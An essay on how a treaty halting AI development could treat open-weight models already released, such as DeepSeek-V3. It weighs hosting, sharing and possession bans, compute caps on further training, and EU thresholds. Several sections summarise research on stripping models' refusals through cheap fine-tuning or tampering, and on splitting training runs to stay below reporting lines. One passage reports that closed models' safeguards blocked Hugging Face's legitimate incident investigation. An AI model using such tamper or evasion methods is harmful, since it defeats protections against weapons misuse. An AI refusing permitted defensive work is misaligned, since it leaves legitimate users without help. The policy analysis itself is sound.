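The main objection to exemption is that everyone, including criminals and hostile governments, will be able to use at least the best exempt model, whatever the treaty does about new ones. Safeguards will not help much, since Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced open models without them, as Özcan and colleagues report.

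The floor is already well above V3 because stronger models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are also public. It could rise further without new releases if people found better ways to use the existing weights.

Supporters of exemption reply that publication created this floor and that a ban would not remove it. Criminals would keep their copies, while hospitals and security companies would delete theirs. Alexander reports that supporters of open weights make a version of this argument when they say that good people can use open models to defend themselves against bad people.

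This reply holds for determined and well-funded criminals, but less so for everyone else. Most people who misuse a model are unlikely to have stored a copy years in advance. They will use whatever they can find, which under a full exemption would include cheap services, fast downloads and helpful instructions. A ban would make all of these scarcer, even if thousands of private copies remained. The main disagreement is over how much scarcer, which depends on how well a hosting ban would work.

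Hardware also limits who can run the exempted models. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for V3's 688 gigabytes but not for K3's 1,560. A small group could therefore run V3 at full speed on unmonitored chips but would struggle with K3. This protection is not very strong, because the draft limits computing power but not memory. Sixteen of Nvidia's later H200 chips have about the same computing power and could hold K3. Compression would also shrink the files. If drafters want to exempt the largest open models and still keep them out of unmonitored hands, they should limit memory as well as computing power.

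danielms's argument does not answer the objection, because it concerns AIs that improve themselves, while the floor matters mostly for crime and terrorism. For a treaty whose only purpose is to prevent superintelligence, a floor at the level of V3 is probably tolerable, given limits on further training and large clusters. A treaty meant to prevent biological attacks as well would have to examine the exempt models one by one. V3 would very likely pass such a review, but a drafter could not assume the same of K3.1 Pro or of whatever comes out next spring.

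## Banning the hosting, sharing or possession of old weights

A treaty that did not exempt DeepSeek-V3 could ban hosting the weights for download, sharing them directly between users, selling access to the model, or keeping a private copy. Each ban would apply to different people, and inspectors could detect some violations far more easily than others.

None of these bans would achieve much if it covered only V3, because anyone who lost access could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also public and considerably better. A ban is worth considering only if it covers every public model above some level of capability, including many besides V3.

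### Closing the download pages

A hosting ban would apply to Hugging Face, GitCode, ModelScope and any smaller site that offers the weights. Regulators can find these pages as easily as users can. Hugging Face records a hash for every large file, so it could automatically block exact re-uploads of V3. It could also catch many compressed copies by checking the number and arrangement of a model's layers, but this check would also flag R1 and other models with V3's architecture.

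Developers and platforms have withdrawn models several times, and copies have survived each time. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices to remove copies, including one against a GitHub page with a program that downloaded all the files. A copy uploaded by a third party is still on Hugging Face. By July 2023, Meta was offering a successor, Llama 2, for free.

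Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took it down about a day later, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied it under a licence that let them share it, and they put it back on Hugging Face. The marketplace OpenRouter went on selling access to it.

In late August 2024 the US company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face account without giving a public reason. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found child abuse images in the model's training data and urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. An unaffiliated account soon posted a copy of the deleted model on Hugging Face. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address.

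In May 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image generators and add-ons for them, took down all models designed to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Researchers at Oxford had counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of the banned kind to Hugging Face. The two counts used different methods, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of the models remained available.

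These withdrawals are weak evidence about a legal ban, because no law required Hugging Face to refuse the copies. The LLaMA case comes closest to a legal ban, since Meta claimed copyright, but Meta soon lost its reason to enforce the claim.

Online piracy is a better test of what happens when the law covers many sites. In 2012 British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, and Brett Danaher and colleagues found that its users mostly moved to other pirate sites. When the courts ordered blocks on 19 sites in 2013, the affected users visited paid streaming services about 8% more. A block on 53 sites in 2014 had a similar effect. Closing only DeepSeek's page would probably send people to mirrors, while closing every large host might move some of them to a permitted model. The effect could be larger than for films, because V3 is a much bigger download and very few people can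 run it.

### Sharing between users

A ban on sharing would apply to anyone who passes on a copy, whether through BitTorrent or by lending a friend a hard drive. Investigators can join a BitTorrent exchange and record the internet address of everyone offering pieces of the file, as copyright owners have done for years. But users can hide their addresses with a virtual private network, and lending a drive leaves no trace online.

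Large files make a ban slightly easier to enforce. V3's 688 gigabytes take about 15 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection, and Kimi K3 takes about 35. A BitTorrent download also can't finish unless the people online at the time have every piece between them. If the risk of prosecution persuades most of them to disconnect, a large model could become hard to download this way even though many copies exist on private drives. A model small enough for a laptop would be much easier to keep in circulation.

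One early attempt by a government to withdraw a dangerous file involved plans for a 3D-printed gun. In May 2013 the US group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. Within days the State Department demanded that the group remove them, citing export rules for weapons, and the group complied. People had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, and The Pirate Bay had a copy.

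In 2018 the government settled a lawsuit by agreeing to let the group publish its plans. Several states objected, and a federal judge blocked the release on 31 July. The group's founder then began selling the files directly to American customers, reasoning that the order covered only free posting online. If a treaty banned only one way of distributing V3, people would probably look for another, so it would be better to ban "making available to others" by any means.

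Comparing V3 to gun plans probably overstates how easily V3 would spread under a ban, because gun plans are tiny files and newer designs still circulate. But the State Department acted within days of the plans' publication, while a treaty would start years after V3's release, so copies of V3 would have had more time to spread.

### Stopping companies from serving the model

A ban on serving would apply to cloud companies, firms that specialise in running open models, and developers who build apps on those models. It could also cover companies that run V3 only for their own staff. Regulators can find commercial services from their price lists and buy access to confirm which model they use. If a company sold V3 under another name, inspectors could compare its answers with those of a known copy. Internal use is harder to detect, though employees, auditors and insurers may learn of it.

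The best argument for a ban is that governments can enforce it against the companies that host and run models. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown professor writing for Tech Policy Press, opposes banning open models as a category but thinks a government should ban those that fail safety tests. He notes that bans on guns and on child abuse images are useful even though some people break them. Most people would get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service like Amazon's, and US law can reach both. The model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses don't want to get it that way. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, similarly argued in June 2026 that a government could keep companies from using, hosting or serving banned models even while downloads continued.

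On this view, a ban can succeed without erasing any copies if it deters companies from selling the model to millions of people, building products on it and paying engineers to improve it. Khawam likewise thinks export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

MacCarthy overstates his case when he writes that bad actors "would have to" use a platform or a cloud company, because someone who saved V3 in 2025 and owns a suitable machine needs neither. He names offshore companies as the real enforcement problem. A firm in a country outside the treaty could serve V3 to customers anywhere, and a member state could do little except block its website and payments. MacCarthy's remedy is cooperation with China, which a treaty modeled on the MIRI draft would already require.

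Governments have so far found it easier to restrict a service or their own staff than the weights themselves. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but V3, the model behind it, stayed on Hugging Face. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the US Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. To comply, the Pentagon only had to search machines it already controlled.

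Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on these models works through government purchasing, and she doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. She also argues that weights cannot be embargoed like equipment. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), she, Jennifer Tridgell and John Speed Meyers later examined what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Her doubts seem justified for downloads, but they are a weaker objection to a ban on serving the models, because datacentres are physical equipment, like Huawei's radio masts, and their owners usually have registered addresses.

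A government might deter many companies from using old weights without passing a ban. The Stack's *Open models, closed thinking* quotes an OpenAI executive's remark that Washington could have every agency issue "soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. A bank's lawyers might well tell it to drop a Chinese model because of a vague warning. But this would be a poor way to carry out a treaty, since other members could not tell whether the United States was complying, and cautious companies would drop harmless models too.

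### The American dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 made this question urgent in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had been considering sanctions against Chinese labs it accused of stealing American research. The alleged theft was distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Sharma describes reports of a possible executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Another option was to add the labs to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to deal with. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says this would have effectively barred US companies from using the labs' models without a licence.

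Some of the main companies that would have to carry out a hosting or serving ban have signed the industry's open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia organised and which is dated 24 July 2026. They include Hugging Face and GitHub, which host models, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which rent out chips or sell access to models. The letter had 77 signatories by the following Tuesday, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, and more than 230 by September.

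The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry distinct risks but argue that a ban is the wrong response. They say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They also argue that early restrictions would push development abroad.

Google and OpenAI signed a few days late, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics had already accused the closed labs of seeking rules that would protect their own business. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

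Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that forbidding US businesses to use these models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be behind them. He would rather require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

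Amodei also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt was unconvinced by the reply. The full headline of his article, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), adds that the company wants to ban everything that makes them good. He thinks developers will build on open models whatever the US government does, so restrictions would only ensure that the models are foreign. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

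Most of these objections concern one country banning another's products. They are much weaker against a treaty that both the United States and China have joined and that covers both countries' models. Development can't move abroad so easily if the main alternative location has the same rule, and each country has less reason to retaliate. The objections remain strong if important countries stay outside the treaty.

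Amodei's point about legitimate businesses depends on the treaty's purpose. If the aim is to stop terrorists, a rule that only law-abiding companies follow won't stop most of them. But large companies with many chips are the main concern for a treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence, so a rule that binds them is useful even if criminals ignore it.

Amodei's tests would not settle what to do about V3 either, because they take place before release. A government could test V3 now, but MacCarthy argues that safety reviews have no force unless it becomes illegal to distribute a model that fails. If V3 failed, the government would have to choose between banning its distribution and leaving the result without effect.

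### Private copies and the British offence

A possession ban would apply to every private holder, but police would mostly find V3 while searching a computer for another reason or after a tip-off. The ban would therefore mainly stop people who know about the law and want to obey it. Some legislatures have accepted this limitation for other dangerous files. In 2015, for example, New South Wales made it a crime to possess digital plans for making a gun, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

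Section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, will make it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI model that has been made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence in England and Wales will be five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in late August, when the Act's official text still marked it as prospective. Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act* guide.

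The section covers any "thing" used for this purpose, including a program, electronic data or an online service, so model weights plainly qualify. It has several defences:

- A person who received the model without asking for it is not guilty if they got rid of it within a reasonable time.
- A person who has or supplies the model can show that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it.
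- Police, the intelligence agencies and the online safety regulator, Ofcom, can handle such models as part of their work.
- A website that stores users' files is safe if it did not know about the model and removed it promptly after finding out.

A treaty could borrow most of these rules for V3. The defence for people who did not know would protect a university with a forgotten backup. The rule for websites would need to be stricter, because a platform that waited for complaints could leave V3 online under another name for months. Checking every upload against the known hashes of a short list of banned models would be a modest burden.

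The British offence is easier to apply than a ban on V3 would be, because it concerns what somebody has done to the model. Offenders take an ordinary image generator and train it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The resulting model has no lawful use outside policing and safety testing, so possessing it is good evidence of a criminal purpose. The government also says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Unmodified general-purpose models stay legal, even though some could produce such images.

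V3 has a great many lawful uses, so having a copy is almost no evidence of what its owner intends. A ban would apply to hospitals and students as well as terrorists. Prosecutors would have to decide which holders to pursue, or courts would have to punish people who had done no harm. Parliament has been sparing with this kind of rule, even for image generators. A related section, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make or supply tools for faking intimate pictures, but not to possess them.

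The Act also shows how a government might look for files on private devices. Border officers will be able to make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse images. A scan compares the device's contents with a police database of known files and takes about 15 seconds. In a consent-based trial, officers got useful intelligence from 70% of the 44 devices they examined.

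This method suits V3 in one way, because DeepSeek published the weights in more than 160 files and a scan would need to match only one. But the scan would miss a compressed version, and people can send V3 over the internet instead of carrying it across a border. Officers would also rarely have grounds for suspicion, since most people with a copy of V3 behave like everyone else.

### Who would lose access to V3

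The table gives the likely effect of each ban, assuming that most countries with large technology companies enforce it and that it covers stronger open models too.

| Ban | Casual users | Companies | Researchers | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Stops most people who would run V3 at home, but not those who use a chat service | Small effect on those that already have a copy | Makes it hard to begin a study or repeat one | Delays those without a copy |
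| Sharing between users | Deters most | Very small effect, since few depend on it | Cuts off informal exchange of models | Adds some risk of being traced |
| Commercial serving | Stops nearly all | Ends sales, and internal use if the text covers it | Forces them to find their own hardware | Forces them to use their own or foreign hardware |
| Private possession | Makes offenders of those who keep a copy | Near-complete compliance | Ends the work unless there is an exemption | Adds a charge if police find the copy |

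For casual users, the serving ban matters most by far. Few people have a desktop that can run V3 at a useful speed, so nearly all its users rely on somebody else's machine. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models run on personal devices. For those smaller models, a closed download page would be the main obstacle.

Companies would mostly obey all four bans, because they have assets to lose and staff who might report them. Their costs would depend on how deeply they had built V3 into their products. A company using an unmodified V3 might only have to connect its software to another model, but one that had fine-tuned V3 would have to redo and recheck that work. Delaying a ban would make replacement more expensive. Sharma recounts that Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American phone networks, that the approved cost grew to $4.98 billion, and that the job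 is unfinished after six years. Software is far cheaper to replace than radio masts, but a ban adopted in 2030 would still disrupt many more businesses than one adopted today.

A ban would inconvenience a determined attacker more than it would limit what they could do. The attacker could keep an old copy or find another through BitTorrent, and rent chips from a company abroad under a false description. Each step takes money or skill and risks discovery, which could stop an impulsive or incompetent person but would not stop an intelligence service. A possession ban would also let police charge a suspect before an attack, though most countries already have laws against preparing one.

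Security teams would lose more from a ban than these attackers would. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work, because the evidence contained real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It finished in hours a job that would usually take days, and its sensitive data stayed in-house.

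Defenders would lose little if a ban covered only V3, which is much weaker than GLM 5.2, but any sensible ban would also have to cover newer models, which they would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected security firms access to advanced models for defensive work, which could replace part of what a ban took away. However, these programmes help only the selected firms and usually involve sending data to an outside provider.

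Safety researchers also depend on open weights. They have to inspect or alter a model's weights to find out how it represents a false statement or how easily further training removes its refusals, and providers of closed models rarely allow that. Many published experiments used V3 or its relatives, and other scientists could no longer check the results if keeping those models became illegal.

An exemption for research would prevent much of this damage. Britain's offence has a version of one, which lets ministers authorise organisations to possess the banned image generators for testing. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government presents this as a way to check a model's safeguards early. A treaty could license universities, security companies and incident-response teams to hold banned general models under similar terms. The licences would have to be in place before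 anyone needed them, because a company under attack cannot wait weeks for approval.

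## Restricting further training of models already public

A treaty could let everyone keep, share and run DeepSeek-V3 but limit how much anyone may strengthen it through further training. The MIRI draft does this by capping post-training at 10²³ FLOP. A university with a forgotten backup of the weights would not have to do anything under this rule, which covers the kind of training that turned V3 into R1.

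Restricting further training relies on the assumption that large changes to a model take a lot of computation, which is hard to hide. This is roughly true of training that makes a model more capable, but training that removes a model's refusals takes very little computation.

### What the caps allow

The rule of thumb for training computation (6 FLOP for each parameter in use and each token) also works for fine-tuning. For one billion tokens of further training on V3, it gives:

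6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Under the cap, a company could train V3 on about 450 billion tokens in one run, and could use 45 billion before it had to report the run. A billion tokens is roughly the text of 7,500 books, and most fine-tuning uses far less. A hospital that trained V3 on 100 million tokens of its own notes would use 1/450 of the amount that requires reporting.

Many people fine-tune a model by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. This saves about a third of the arithmetic, so the same cap on computation allows more training.

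The table shows the formula's results for other open models. The last column gives a third of each model's original training computation, a fraction that matters under EU rules. The figure for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot AI trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3.

| Model | Parameters in use | Tokens at the reporting line (10²² FLOP) | Tokens at the cap (10²³ FLOP) | One third of original training |
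|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 210 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 billion | 450 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 billion | 160 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 billion | 41 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A fixed cap therefore allows less text for larger models. This seems right for a treaty meant to stop AI from advancing, since larger models are usually stronger to begin with.

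The reporting line is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues justify it partly by noting that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, but that evidence comes from small models trained from scratch. Someone who uses 10²² FLOP to train V3 further starts with a model already trained with more than 300 times as much compute, and ends with one at least as capable in their chosen field. Drafters who want a reporting line for old models need evidence about how such runs change strong models.

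### How much training makes a model much stronger

The best-documented case is still R1. DeepSeek made it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training favours the ones that score well. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts this stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, $1 million and 2 trillion generated tokens. The compute and token figures are consistent. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, and training on it takes 6. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so 2 trillion tokens take 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

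If a treaty counted the training but not the writing, the total would drop from six times the cap to a little over four. At the same price per operation, the cap would allow about $170,000 of reinforcement learning.

Other developers soon went further. OpenAI used ten times as much computation to train its o3 model in reasoning as it had for o1, the model's predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. OpenAI has not published the absolute amounts, but if o1 took about as much as R1, which had similar test results, o3 would have taken about sixty times the cap.

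The company Cursor has since shown how much further training an outsider can give an open model. It built Composer 2, a programming model, from the public weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the model's general training on text rich in code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the finished model's training computation came from the original, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same starting weights, in May 2026, and its own share of the training computation was 85%, according to *Model Drop* (2026).

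The absolute amounts are less certain. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot AI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor would then have added about 8.6 × 10²⁴ to make Composer 2 and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to make Composer 2.5, or roughly 86 and 160 times the cap. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the result ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The MIRI draft would have prevented this, since it treats even Cursor's continued general training as post-training.

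### What developers could still do under the cap

The cap would not stop all improvement, because the gains from reinforcement learning come gradually. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* calls it remarkable that the method has worked so well with so little computation. A developer who stopped at a sixth of R1's total would lose some of the gain but probably keep much of it.

The developer could also compensate for less training by running the model for longer on each question, which the MIRI draft permits. According to *How well does RL scale*, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference, and a 10,000-fold increase helps about as much as a hundredfold one, so the equivalent increase in inference is roughly the square root of the increase in training. If that pattern held for V3, a developer could make up for a sixfold cut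 in training by using about 2.4 times as much computation per answer, and for an 86-fold cut by using about nine times as much. The pattern probably doesn't apply to a model that has never learned to reason at length. Extra inference also costs money on every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. The cap would therefore limit cheap mass use of a stronger model more than it would limit the quality of answers a patient user could get.

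Training a model on another model's answers is a bigger gap in the restriction. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, which made the models much better at mathematics. If such examples average 10,000 tokens, one pass through all of them would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, less than a fifth of the amount that a developer would have to report.

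Writing the examples would add little to this total, about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP if the model writing them were also the size of V3. Training the stronger model takes far more computation, but somebody else has already done that.

Distillation of this kind mostly spreads abilities that already exist. If a halt stopped the strongest models from improving, people could use distillation to bring V3 closer to them but would struggle to take it further. A treaty aimed only at preventing superintelligence might accept this, but one also meant to stop weapons-related abilities from spreading could not rely on a FLOP cap and would have to control access to the stronger model's answers.

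### Seventy-three days on sixteen chips

Enforcement depends on whether anyone can exceed the cap unnoticed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their theoretical speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, they would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. The draft lets people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities, so no inspector would be there when the run passed the cap. After a year, the run would have used 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the cap.

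Two eight-chip servers draw about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out in electricity records. The draft calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales, and it protects whistleblowers, but a small team that bought its chips years earlier might still go unnoticed.

Such a team would still face practical obstacles. DeepSeek trained V3 at about 23% of its chips' theoretical speed, and at that rate the team's run would take more than five months instead of 73 days. Memory is a greater problem. Training requires storing several extra numbers for every weight being adjusted, so adjusting all of V3's weights would normally require several terabytes of memory, while sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes. The team could instead train an adapter, pick a smaller model, or move data in and out of ordinary memory, which would make the run much slower. Scher and colleagues' figure therefore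 fits small models better than it fits V3.

The limit on unmonitored chips does more than the cap to prevent big secret improvements. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would need over fourteen months to match the computation used for R1's reinforcement learning, and about seventeen years to match the computation Cursor probably used on Composer 2. A government that hid a thousand chips could do the same work in a few months. The cap mainly affects companies that train in monitored datacentres, where inspectors can check how much computation they use.

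The finished model may be easier to notice than the training. A company that sold access to a greatly improved V3 would attract questions, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2. Cursor's announcement did not mention Kimi, but a developer found the name K2.5 in data that Cursor's service sent back, according to Particle.news. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin, and Moonshot AI said that the use was authorised. But nobody had tried very hard to hide the origin, and a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service wouldn't put its model on sale. Even investigators who have a retrained model can't tell from the weights alone how many operations went into it.

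### Adding up separate runs

The MIRI draft does not specify whether the compute of successive runs on the same weights is added together, so a developer could split R1's reinforcement learning into 62 runs of just under 10²² FLOP, each starting where the last one stopped. Each run would take about a week on 16 H100s. Read literally, Article IV would not require reporting any of them.

The treaty body could reply that 62 consecutive runs with one purpose are a single run. The draft's broad definition of a training run allows that reading but doesn't require it. A developer who paused for a month, changed the data and started again could reasonably argue that the runs were separate.

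The obvious remedy is to cap cumulative training, but drafters would have to decide whose training to add up. Suppose one company trains V3 with 6 × 10²² FLOP and publishes the new model, and another company then adds 6 × 10²² more. If the treaty counts all training since entry into force on any descendant of V3, the second company has exceeded the cap, perhaps without knowing how much training the first one did. If the treaty counts each company's training separately, ten cooperating companies could each add 9 × 10²² FLOP in turn and together exceed R1's total.

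Runs of that size would need approval, so the treaty body would at least see the pattern and could refuse the next one. The main weakness is chains of smaller, unreported runs. A workable rule might require each developer to add up its own training on the same model family over twelve months and report once the total passes 10²² FLOP. It could also require anyone who publishes a retrained model to state how much training it has received since the treaty began. Some would lie or leave the figure out, but most companies would have little reason to.

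Merging needs similar treatment, because otherwise ten teams could each train a copy of V3 below the limit and then average the weights. This loophole is smaller than the one consecutive runs would leave, since averaging ten models is usually much less effective than training one model for ten times as long.

### Removing a model's refusals

A limit on further training does not protect a model's refusals of dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, because removing those refusals takes so little computation.

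In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal processing, and searched for the most effective settings. They scored how fully and convincingly the models complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering while losing no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This includes five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against such changes.

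These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the study is only indirect evidence about V3. But people have already removed the refusals from much larger open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, and given the arithmetic, there is little reason to expect V3's size to protect it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that other researchers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The paper's own tests ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Even that much training would take only 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on V3, less than a hundredth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

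Lowering the cap would not solve the problem, because a cap strict enough to stop people from training away a model's refusals would also prohibit nearly all useful fine-tuning. Some forms of tampering involve no training, so no FLOP limit would cover them.

People can also damage safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and one of the leading protections quickly stopped working. A hospital that adapted V3 to its own records might make the model refuse fewer requests without intending to or noticing.

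To preserve refusals, a treaty would therefore need a rule about purpose or result, separate from the compute cap. It could forbid people to make or supply a version of V3 altered to answer requests for help with biological weapons. Such a rule would work much like the British offence for image generators, and would be easier to enforce against websites that advertise such versions than against individuals who make their own. It would need an exception for safety researchers. Hossain and colleagues stripped safeguards from models in their experiments, and developers need such tests to learn what malicious users could do with a model.

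### Safeguards that survive further training

A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that there is no evidence that new training methods will withstand this sort of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues' study is a partial exception. They tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material rather than teaching it to refuse.

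Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword filter, and a small AI classifier could review the rest. The most thorough version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword filter flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, or about a day and a half on 80 H100s.

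The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one type of question about the removed subject. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, in attacks that each took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The filtered models resisted these attacks for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after the main training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

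A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined access to such information with fine-tuning. The questions tested background knowledge, which falls far short of the ability to make a weapon. Filtering can remove facts but probably not general skills, so it would do less to stop a model from writing malicious code or deceiving people.

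The researchers' attacks were also far smaller than the training that a treaty might leave unrestricted. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train one of these models on about 240 billion tokens without reporting it, nearly 800 times as much text as in the tests. Few attackers could find that much relevant material, so the shortage of text may protect a filtered model more than the cap would. Still, the tests ran for only 17 hours on two chips, and they don't show that a model would resist 73 days of training on sixteen.

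None of this can help with V3. DeepSeek finished the main training in 2024, and whatever the model learned about biology is already spread through its weights. To benefit from filtering, the company would have to remove the documents and retrain the model from scratch, which the MIRI draft's general limit would forbid. The drafters could allow an exception, but anyone who wanted the biological knowledge could keep using the old copies.

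Protections that developers add later, either during fine-tuning or by repairing the model afterwards, have the same problem with old copies. Hossain and colleagues point out that both kinds require control over the fine-tuning, which a company has when it offers fine-tuning as a service but not when people have the weights.

A treaty could still make filtering the training data a condition for publishing new open models below the compute limit. Filtering would be inexpensive and, unlike safeguards added after training, might last.

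### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU also had to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Its AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it, but doesn't specify when somebody who modifies the model takes on those duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

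For V3, the EU threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times the MIRI cap. If a company other than DeepSeek had turned V3 into R1, it would have used less than a fifth of the original computation and would still have counted only as a modifier under the guideline. One of the most important improvements to an open model would therefore have fallen below the EU threshold.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computation on a larger model. It considered a third of the original model's training compute enough to significantly change the model's capabilities or risks. A relative threshold makes sense for documentation requirements, but it would work against a treaty limiting capabilities, because it would allow more further training on stronger models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a modifier could use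 more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over a hundred times the MIRI cap.

Exceeding the MIRI cap is a violation, while exceeding the EU threshold mainly triggers the Act's documentation and copyright duties, which cover only the modification. The duties are heavier for models that may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and include safety evaluations and incident reports. The MIRI draft's closest equivalent to the EU threshold is its reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, about a hundred times lower than the EU figure for V3.

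In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet its test and called the test forward-looking. By Robinson's account, Cursor has since used about three times the original model's training computation to make Composer 2, nine times what the test requires. If K2.5 took as much training as estimated above, the combined total would also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission counts the training of reused weights in that total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by starting from someone else's model.

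Treaty drafters could borrow this way of counting. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate private training examples, including those the developer discarded. It excludes the computation used to generate publicly available examples and the computation used in the original training of any model the developer distills. The second exclusion is practical, because a modifier may not know how much computation the other model's training took, but it leaves the gap for distillation open.

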